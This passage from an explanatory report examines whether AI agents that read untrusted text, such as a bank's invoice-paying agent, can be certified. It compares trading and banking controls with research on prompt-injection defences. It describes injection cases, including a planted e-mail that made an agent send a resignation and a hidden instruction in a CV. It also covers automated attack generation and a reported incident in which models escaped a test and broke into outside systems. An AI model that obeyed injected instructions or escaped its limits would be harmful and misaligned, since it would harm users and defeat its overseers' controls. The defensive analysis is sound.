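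In April the agencies also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies don't appear to have published it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has separately issued a different request. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that it mentions agentic AI but is about the FDIC's examinations of banks' computer systems. One of its questions is how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of a technology from a properly controlled experiment.

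### Trading rules that limit the algorithm

Trading regulators dealt much earlier with software that acts on information from strangers. Anyone who can place an order can change the prices that a trading program reads. Some traders have placed orders they meant to cancel so that other people's programs would react to false demand, an illegal practice called spoofing. Regulators require limits on what a firm's algorithm can do, but they don't make the firm prove that it would never respond to spoofed orders.

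In the United States, the main rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's checks must block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so that customers can't loosen them. An AI agent that could edit its own payment limit would violate the same principle.

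Every year, the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. The certificate doesn't cover the quality of the algorithm's decisions, so the chief executive can sign it without knowing what the algorithm will do, provided the controls will stop it at the limit.

The same approach gives the bank a ceiling on what it could lose through the invoice agent. Let $v$ be the largest payment the code allows, $r$ the number of payments it allows per hour, $T$ the hours before someone stops the agent, and $C$ a cap on the day's total. If someone stops the agent on the same day, the loss in payments, $L$, satisfies

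$$L \le \min(C,\; v \times r \times T)$$

If the agent can make 30 payments an hour of up to $20,000 each, and nobody notices for two hours, the second term is $1.2 million. A daily cap of $250,000 would lower the ceiling to that amount, even if staff noticed nothing until evening. That limit holds for any e-mail the agent might read, as long as the code works and the agent has no other way to move money.

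The European Union regulates the algorithm itself more closely. Under RTS 6, a 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, a firm must test an algorithm away from the live market and check that it would keep working under stress. One stress test runs the firm's systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The firm then releases the algorithm cautiously, limiting such things as the number of securities it trades and the value of its orders.

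Once the algorithm is live, controls block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable the strategy until a designated staff member turns it back on. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. For the firm's annual self-assessment, its risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it.

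RTS 6 thus combines evidence about the algorithm with limits that apply if the evidence is wrong. The stress test is poorly suited to agents, because doubling the number of e-mails doesn't show what a single hostile one can do. The automatic stop would work well for them. For example, a bank could disable the invoice agent after ten payments to new accounts and leave it off until a named employee had checked them.

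### Knight Capital and the limit that wasn't connected

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. In its October 2013 order, the SEC traced the loss to a faulty update of the program that sent Knight's customers' orders to the market. Knight had made the update to prepare for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

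The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new service reused a signal that had once switched it on. The function divided a customer's order into many small ones and had originally stopped once those added up to the full amount. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the program that kept count and did not retest the function. When orders with the signal reached the eighth server, the function kept sending small orders to the market even after they had added up to the full amount.

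Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It lost roughly $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. Later, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse because the old function then started on those servers too.

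The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block further orders, so the program could keep trading past it. Knight relied on people to monitor the account. It also didn't compare the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it, so nothing stopped 212 orders from turning into millions. Knight paid a $12 million penalty after the SEC found that it lacked adequate controls immediately before orders reached the market, as well as adequate procedures for installing new code and responding to incidents.

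The SEC found the chief executive's 2012 certificate defective because it didn't certify that Knight's controls complied with the rule. Correct wording alone wouldn't have stopped the trades, but someone who had to confirm that the limits worked might have asked for a demonstration. A tester could have tried to send a simulated order past the $2 million limit and seen that nothing blocked it.

For the invoice agent, a comparable check would match every outgoing payment to an approved invoice and refuse a second payment for the same invoice. The bank would need to test that check separately from the agent, and again after every change to either. Knight's failure began with an incomplete update, and the FDA likewise traced medical device failures to changes made after a product's first release.

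### Attacker-led tests of live systems

Nobody attacked Knight, so its case doesn't show what a capable attacker could do to a bank. To find that out, EU authorities rely on people who try to break in. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo this kind of test, called threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Authorities choose the firms partly by their importance to the financial system.

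The test starts with research into who might attack the firm and how. The firm uses this research to select at least three scenarios, which the testers carry out against live systems that support its critical or important functions. This active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend its systems do not, so the test also measures whether they detect the attack.

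If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to a system they failed to enter, so that they can find out what an attacker could do from there. For the invoice agent, the control team could let testers assume that an injection had worked and see how far the agent's permissions would take them. The testers would then not spend all 12 weeks searching for an injection that works, and they would test the controls that matter after one succeeds.

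Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attacks together, and the firm plans how to fix the weaknesses. The authority then issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test as DORA requires. Authorities in other EU countries can accept it instead of ordering their own test. The attestation doesn't certify that the firm is secure. A bank could receive one whether it kept the testers out for 12 weeks or lost control of its payment system on the first day, provided that it followed the procedure and planned its repairs.

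This limits what the attestation certifies, but it lets an authority sign it honestly. Its weakness for agents is that the tests are three years apart, and a supplier could replace the foundation model several times in between. Each replacement could change which injections work, while the attestation would still describe a test of the old model.

### What supervisors were asking about agents

By autumn 2026, the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about their AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 13 October that relies on unnamed sources. The agencies asked what limits banks place on agents, what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority, who monitors and approves agents' actions, and whether people still take part in key decisions. They also asked whether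 banks can trace an agent's decisions afterwards and how they would shut an agent down. The agencies were still gathering information and hadn't told banks what the answers should be.

In Britain, supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to consider recovery systems entirely separate from their main technology, so that a bank could keep operating if an attack disabled everything else. The UK authorities planned to work with the industry instead of adding requirements. In the euro area, supervisors wanted banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. The European Central Bank had given banks until the end of October to produce plans against cyber threats that use AI. One source said some firms still had significant gaps.

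US state regulators supervise about 79 per cent of the country's banks. In September, their umbrella group published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which the federal government now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but examiners can use it to sort each use of AI into one of four risk tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as the lowest risk, where people stay in control and no customer or financial data is exposed, and Tier 1 as the highest, where the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. A simple program that can start payments may therefore rank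 as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well the bank can explain its outputs, and where the system came from, including whether the bank built or bought it. As with the FDA's grid, none of the factors directly measures how many strangers can write content that the agent reads.

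The framework does deal with hostile text elsewhere, listing prompt injection as a risk. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), it suggests giving agents only the permissions they need, limiting how fast they can act and testing the fallback for when they stop. It also notes that an agent can do the wrong things while running normally in a technical sense, which a bank that watches only for crashes would miss.

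The OCC accepts that conventional validation may not be enough for agents. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) attributes this to outputs that vary from run to run, frequent changes and dependence on other companies' foundation models. Testing should therefore include hostile inputs and similar prompts that might produce different behaviour. A person who must approve an action needs enough information, skill, time and authority to refuse it.

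Banks may also describe an agent's permitted actions "in terms that can be tested", according to the framework as quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For the invoice agent, "cannot pay an account added within the past 48 hours" would meet that standard because a tester can add an account and try to make the agent pay it, while "handles supplier payments responsibly" is too vague to test. The OCC suggests that a bank may treat any activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. This would catch some successful attacks that did no damage.

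### The limits banks placed on their own agents

Several large and mid-sized US banks had tightened their own controls on AI agents by late November. According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), they were reacting to a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. No bank had been affected by such an incident. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't show how widely banks had adopted each measure.

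Some banks were separating agents from critical systems and restricting which credentials they could use. Banks were also limiting how long an agent could run and how much work it could do. They kept passwords and activity records out of agents' reach, so that an agent couldn't alter evidence of what it had done. Some were studying how to detect an agent using an employee's credentials. Others were testing backup procedures for work such as loan processing, because a kill switch is hard to use if the bank can't operate without the agent. Separately, banks had been blocking customers from using outside agents in their accounts.

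One source told Reuters that the July incident showed why written instructions may not be enough to control an agent. The OpenAI models bypassed their restrictions without any prompt injection, but most of the banks' limits would work against injection too. Separation would not work for an agent that pays invoices, because the agent needs the bank's payment system to do its job, whereas a bank can keep a research assistant away from that system.

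### Medicine and finance compared

A broker can use a single limit to cover many different mistakes because trading losses add up in dollars. A hospital can't total harm to patients this way, since one wrong prescription renewal may do more harm than 100 others combined, so a manufacturer needs a separate safeguard for each serious hazard. The invoice agent could use a spending cap like a broker's, but the prescription agent would need separate limits for each drug.

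| | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| What do firms test? | The finished device against written requirements, and sometimes its performance in patient care; its security against hired attackers | Models against later outcomes; trading algorithms away from the market and under stress; in the EU, selected firms' live systems against hired attackers |
| What do they assume will fail? | The software, when the manufacturer assigns its safety class | No general assumption; trading controls allow for an algorithm that sends bad orders, and DORA testers can receive access they failed to gain |
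| What do they limit? | The device's intended use, and the ways a failure could injure a patient | The price, size and total value of orders; the decisions for which a bank uses a model |
| Who signs? | The FDA authorises the device, using evidence for which the manufacturer is responsible | A US broker's chief executive certifies its trading controls; an EU trading firm's senior management approves its annual validation report; an EU authority attests that a DORA test followed the rules |
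| What do they watch afterwards? | Injuries, malfunctions, newly found vulnerabilities and the effects of software changes | Model performance, live orders and trading positions; bank examiners also review the firm's controls |

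## The view that no certificate can be given

The most pessimistic answer is that nobody can honestly certify an agent that reads untrusted content, however many tests it passes. The argument has three premises:

1. A language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data, so any text the agent reads might redirect it.
2. Nobody knows which texts will do so, and nobody has a method for finding them all.
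3. An attacker chooses what the agent reads, and can keep trying until something works.

Therefore, passing a set of tests doesn't justify any general statement about how the agent will behave when strangers write to it.

Among all the texts the agent could receive, let $T$ be the ones that testers tried and $B$ the ones that make the agent do harm. A perfect test result shows that none of the tested texts is harmful, or $T \cap B = \varnothing$. A certificate of complete resistance makes the much stronger claim that $B = \varnothing$. A small $B$ makes accidents rare, but it protects against an attacker only if its members are also hard to find.

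One reply is that regulators, including the FDA, don't certify any software against every input. This answers the demand for complete resistance, but it works less well against the claim that test results are weak evidence about untested attacks, because an attacker looks for inputs unlike the tested ones. How far a good test result can be trusted then depends on evidence, including experiments in which researchers broke published defences by adapting their attacks.

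### The comparison with SQL injection

Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. If a web page asks for a customer's name and the program behind it carelessly pastes the answer into an SQL command, an attacker can type something that the database treats partly as a name and partly as a new command. David C notes that one innocent-looking field can let an attacker extract or change the whole database.

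Parameterised queries solve this. The developer first sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name. The database fixes the command's structure before it puts the customer's answer into the slot, so it treats whatever the customer typed as a name, even if it looks like a command.

An engineer who has checked that a program handles all its queries this way can say that no name will ever be run as a command, without testing every name. A language model has no slot whose contents are treated only as data, so nobody can give the same assurance about the invoice agent's e-mails.

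David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score applicants' CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. If the developer marks each CV as data, an engineer could measure how often the marking works but couldn't rule out a CV that defeats it.

David C prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the risk. He is less certain about the future, writing that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection has been. His argument depends on current models not enforcing a boundary between instructions and data, so it would not apply to a model that did.

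Even that model could still accept false information. An agent that never took instructions from an e-mail could still accept its false claim that a supplier had changed banks, just as a parameterised query will store a false account number.

### OpenAI's statements on a full solution

OpenAI, which sells agents, largely accepts the premises. Its ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic security guarantees challenging.

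The post also describes how OpenAI looks for texts that make this agent fail. It trained a language model to write injections through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The attacking model could send a draft to a simulator, which showed how the browser agent would reason and act after reading it. It then revised and retested the draft several times before settling on a final version. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted e-mail and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

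Some of the strategies this search found had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This supports the second premise, since capable people had looked for failures and missed some. It supports the third premise less strongly, because the attacking model had access to the browser agent's private reasoning, which an outsider would not have. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, but the post has no figures for how often attacks worked before or after that training.

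OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. These attacks are harder to filter. A filter can look for text that gives the model orders, but a polite and plausible request for payment looks much like the invoice agent's normal mail.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which also persist, and aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive. It doesn't conclude that people should stop using agents. In September 2026, it described the safeguards for dots, its always-on agents, in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*. These safeguards include a separate check before a dot acts.

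The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams because users can learn to recognise social engineering, whereas only OpenAI can repair a technical flaw in its model. The article argues that it is hard to justify using agents for sensitive tasks such as banking until the flaw is repaired. David C says only that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

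Whether that risk is acceptable depends partly on what would happen without the agent. A bank that gives up its invoice agent goes back to clerks, who also pay fraudulent invoices, and nobody certifies that a clerk will resist every deception. A clinic that gives up its prescription agent may leave some patients waiting for medicine. The pessimist can accept all this and still refuse to sign a certificate, because using an agent can be worth the risk even when nobody can vouch for its safety.

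### What theory shows about filters

A filter might catch dangerous text before it reaches a model that can't separate instructions from data, but two theoretical results limit what such a filter could do. Both come from work on stopping models from producing harmful content, not on protecting agents.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that judging whether text has a forbidden meaning is undecidable, which means that no procedure can give the right answer in every case. A version of the argument for agents starts by imagining one that can carry out any computation, with unlimited time and memory. For any program $P$, an attacker could write a text $x_P$ that gets the agent to run $P$ and to make a fraudulent payment if $P$ ever finishes. Then

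$$x_P \text{ causes the payment} \iff P \text{ finishes}$$

A filter that classified all such texts correctly could also determine whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so no such filter can exist.

Real agents don't have unlimited time. If the invoice agent always stops after 50 steps, the bank could in principle run a copy of it on each e-mail and see what happens, although the copy might sample different actions from the original. The proof also concerns a filter that never wrongly accepts or rejects an e-mail. A bank could instead use a filter that rejects everything it can't clear, for example by accepting only forms containing an amount, a date and an account number from a fixed list. This filter would be easy to build but would reject most of the e-mails that make an agent useful.

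Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a result that doesn't require unlimited computation. It uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message so that recovering it takes a set amount of computing time, even for someone with many computers. Suppose that the model can do more computation than the filter. An attacker can then hide a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. For some models, every such filter $F$ satisfies

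$$\left|\Pr[F \text{ blocks } x_{\text{harmful}}] - \Pr[F \text{ blocks } x_{\text{harmless}}]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. If the filter blocked 99 per cent of the disguised requests, it would also block about 99 per cent of the harmless prompts that they resemble.

This result depends on time-lock puzzles being as hard as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved. It also shows only that some models have this weakness, and the invoice agent's model may not be one of them. The result wouldn't apply if a bank gave the filter as much computing power as the model, but a filter that capable would probably be a language model too, which attackers could also try to inject.

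Neither result applies to ordinary code that checks a payment against an approved list, because that code never has to interpret the e-mail. The second main reply to the pessimist is therefore that somebody might be able to certify a limit on the system around the model, even if nobody can certify the model itself. The pessimist's conclusion would then apply only to what the agent can do within that limit, such as paying a dishonest invoice from an approved supplier.

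### Banks that refuse customers' agents

In November 2026 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, argued in a post that AI agents shouldn't yet have access to financial accounts. The post, quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, warns that a successful prompt injection could let a fraudster empty a customer's account. The Institute acknowledges that developers train models to resist these attacks but judges the results "not nearly good enough".

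That claim is about today's agents, and the Institute doesn't appear to think the problem is permanent, since it describes risk management for agents as not "sufficiently developed". In March it had joined the American Bankers Association in asking NIST to concentrate on voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

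Several banks had already acted in October, before the Institute's post, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup don't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or move money, though customers can share read-only data through certain other companies. The broker Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money, which its chief executive said happens 10 to 20 times a week. Wells Fargo chose not to block agents, but rewrote its terms so that customers use them at their own risk.

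The banks have a security reason that doesn't depend on any theory about language models. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions, and the bank has no separate record of what the agent did, so it can't limit the agent without also limiting the customer. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell whether an agent is following a customer's wishes or has gone rogue.

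There is little public evidence of losses. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the October reports didn't establish widespread unauthorised transfers. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though, according to a source familiar with the bank, it had not seen rogue agents on its systems. A pessimist would say the bank was right not to wait, because a period without incidents is weak evidence of what an attacker will do next.

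But banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can handle financial tasks, and investors worried that such agents would move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 per cent on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings, according to an estimate in The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

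JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) adds that the bank uses agents internally and plans to offer them to customers, so it evidently doesn't consider every agent too dangerous to use. Its policy fits better with the narrower view that a bank shouldn't accept agents whose permissions it can't control. It also fits with wanting to keep deposits. That commercial motive doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it makes the blocks weak evidence that agents can't be secured.

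Blocking also works only if a bank can recognise an agent. Oscilar, which sells agent-detection software, identified 198,538 agent sessions on financial, payment and business platforms between 1 September and 22 October. The agent carried no identifying label or signature in 15 per cent of them, according to Help Net Security's *Oscilar Agentic Intelligence brings AI agent detection to real-time risk decisions* (2026). These figures exclude any agents that Oscilar failed to detect. Oscilar's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in this view, calls blocking "a holding pattern".

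Some in the industry prefer restricting agents to refusing them. EFR (2026), a European association of banks and insurers, recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the broker Robinhood already offers customers a separate account for an agent, with hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. An injection could still waste the money in that account, but if the separation works, it couldn't reach the customer's other savings.

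## The view that the limits around the agent can be certified

An agent's developer can list the actions it can take, even though nobody can list the texts it might read. The invoice agent has only a few actions, such as scheduling a payment or replying to a sender. On this view, an engineer should review that list, decide what must never happen, and prove that the code around the model will prevent it whatever the agent reads.

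The proof has to hold even if the model outputs the worst possible request every time, much as a broker's trading limits have to hold when an algorithm sends bad orders. The certificate could therefore be true even if the pessimist is entirely right about language models.

### Non-interference and its exceptions

The strictest limit is one that stops strangers from having any influence on what the agent does. Let $t$ be the trusted input, such as an employee's request and the bank's own records, and let $u$ be the untrusted content. Let $A(t,u)$ be the sequence of privileged actions that follows, meaning actions that could do damage, such as payments. The agent satisfies non-interference if, for every $t$ and any two untrusted inputs $u$ and $u'$,

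$$A(t,u) = A(t,u')$$

A stranger could then rewrite every e-mail in the mailbox without changing a single payment. An agent that summarises e-mails and pays the same rent every month could meet this condition. Because a model samples its answers, a comparison of the payments before and after the rewriting has to hold those random choices fixed.

The invoice agent can't, because its job is to pay different amounts when different invoices arrive. The bank wants e-mails to influence payments, but only in certain ways. Let $g(u)$ be the facts that the bank allows through, say an invoice number and an amount. The weaker requirement is

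$$g(u) = g(u') \;\Rightarrow\; A(t,u) = A(t,u')$$

Two e-mails with the same invoice number and amount must lead to the same payments, whatever else they contain. If the agent also took the payee's account from the invoice, $g$ would include the account number, and a fraudster could choose who gets paid. The bank would do better to leave the account number out of $g$ and have code look it up in the bank's own register.

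A certificate can also rule out particular results without addressing whether untrusted content influences the agent. If $F$ is the set of forbidden actions, the claim is that $A(t,u)$ contains no action in $F$ for any $u$. A ban on paying unapproved accounts has this form, and it can hold even when e-mails determine which approved supplier the agent pays.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft had the same difficulty when they tried to keep secrets from leaking in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They found full non-interference too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. They settled for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It stops the agent from copying secret data to the wrong place, but someone who can see which tools the agent uses may still work out a little of what it read.

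### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split the work between two models. Suppose an employee asks the invoice agent to pay this month's invoice from a stationery supplier. The work would go roughly like this:

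1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the list of tools, but no e-mails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts its number and amount, looks up the supplier's account and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires someone to understand the e-mail, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns the amount, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planning model.
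4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the labels. It might accept an amount that came from an e-mail but refuse an account number that did.

An injection can fool the quarantined model, but it can't add a line to the program, because the planning model finished writing it before any model read the e-mail. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, meaning that the planning model alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions.

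The values that pass through the program are less secure. An attacker might get the quarantined model to report a bill of $450 as $4,500, and the program would pay it unless a policy blocked the payment. As Foerster and colleagues point out, people who know the field have to write those policies by hand, and no method exists for deriving them automatically. CaMeL also can't handle a request such as "do whatever Alice's e-mail asks", because the planning model would have to read the e-mail to know which steps to write.

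A successor, *CaMeLoT* (2026), adds temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before the plan runs. For the invoice agent, such a statement might be that no payment comes before a manager's approval.

### Simpler designs

Many agents could do their work with a simpler system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

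| Design | How it works | What an injection could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing by way of the results |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | What goes into those calls, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
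| Dual model | A planning model handles placeholders, and a quarantined model reads the text behind them | The values behind the placeholders |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's message into a query, then deletes the message | The query, but not the way the model presents the results |

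In their map-reduce example, an agent looks for this month's invoices among many files and e-mails them to the accounts department. If one model read all the files, an instruction planted in one of them could make it send confidential files to an attacker. If a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, a planted instruction can at most get its own file misclassified as an invoice, and an attacker could achieve the same by planting a real invoice.

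The last design would suit the prescription agent. The system could turn a patient's message into a request for a named drug and then delete the message, so a persuasive story about lost tablets would never reach the step that applies the renewal rules.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues agree with the pessimist about general-purpose agents. They think such agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they rely on the current class of language models. Their designs therefore limit the tasks an agent can perform for its user, which also prevents an attacker from making it perform arbitrary tasks.

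### Labels on data and rules on tools

Information-flow control labels data by origin and blocks actions that data of the wrong origin has influenced. In the simplest version, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out, every item is trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$). Anything made from both is untrusted:

$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

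Under this rule, an ordinary agent's whole context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads one e-mail, and a policy that requires trusted payments will block every payment after that. Costa and colleagues built a system, Fides, that avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading.

Sometimes the planner needs to know what the text says. Fides lets it ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A yes or no carries one bit of information, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner see it. The answer can still be wrong, and if the planner asks whether an invoice is due for payment, a false yes may be enough for a fraud to succeed.

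*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by researchers at Berkeley, leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of rules, blocking any call that matches none. A rule might, for example, let the agent send messages to Alice and nobody else. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent gathers information. An injection might cause this model to loosen the rules, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares each new set with the old one. New rules that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any added permission needs approval. In one set of tests, 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

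This guarantees that nobody can extend the agent's permissions silently. The guarantee's usefulness depends on who approves the extensions, since one of Progent's settings approves them all automatically.

A payment rule may also need to specify where a value came from. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system in which a value for a sensitive field, such as the payee, must appear in a source that the task's rules accept. The accepted sources are the user's own request, an authenticated source that the user named, and protected records such as a log of past transactions. Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write will never reach a field guarded in this way, however the attacker phrases the text.

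The proof assumes that the authentication works. If an intruder takes over a supplier's mailbox, the intruder's e-mails will carry the supplier's genuine identity, and a rule that accepts account numbers from that supplier's e-mails will accept the intruder's account number. The proof also covers only where a value came from, not whether it is the right one. If the register lists 200 suppliers, an attacker may still be able to influence which of them the agent pays.

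### What AgentDojo shows about security and cost

Researchers often compare these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 with four simulated settings: an office, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. Each test pairs a task with an attacker goal from the same setting and places an injection in data the agent will read. Code then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker achieved the goal.

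The next table shows their results for agents using GPT-4o. The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column gives the number of successful attacks in all four settings.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
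| Fides with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Policy checks stopped every attack, even on the ordinary agent. Fides's advantage was that it completed more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks, in every area except travel. Without the checks, Fides let 21 attacks through, so hiding text from the planner was not enough to stop every attack.

AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against Fides with checks. Costa and colleagues reached their zeros by discounting cases where the policy had blocked the action, where it permitted the action, or where the attack only altered some text. A zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though some attackers may still have got a message sent. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo placed at least one attack there, whereas a bank would have to label its data without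 knowing where attacks will appear.

In banking, the share of tasks completed fell from almost all to about half. Many of the lost tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. A better model recovers some of the other losses. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, Fides completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent.

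Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, while the agent remained about as useful. The attacks that still worked do not contradict their guarantee, because it concerns permissions, and an attacker may need only a call that the rules allow.

Progent was much less useful when Ma and colleagues tested it on AgentDyn, a different benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the agent completed 46.7 per cent of tasks and 49.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. With Progent, it completed 6.7 per cent of tasks. With ROPE, it completed 36.7 per cent, and 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues describe Progent as writing its rules from the user's request alone, so their test may not reflect how it performs when someone approves later extensions to those rules. They were also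 comparing their own system with its rivals, as most researchers in this field do.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues at Google (2026) object in *CausalArmor* that constantly running controls slow an agent down and restrict it even when nobody is attacking, which is nearly always. Their system intervenes only when a piece of untrusted text seems to influence a proposed action more than the user's request does. It estimates influence by removing each piece in turn and measuring how much less likely the action becomes. When it intervenes, another model cleans that text and the agent chooses again.

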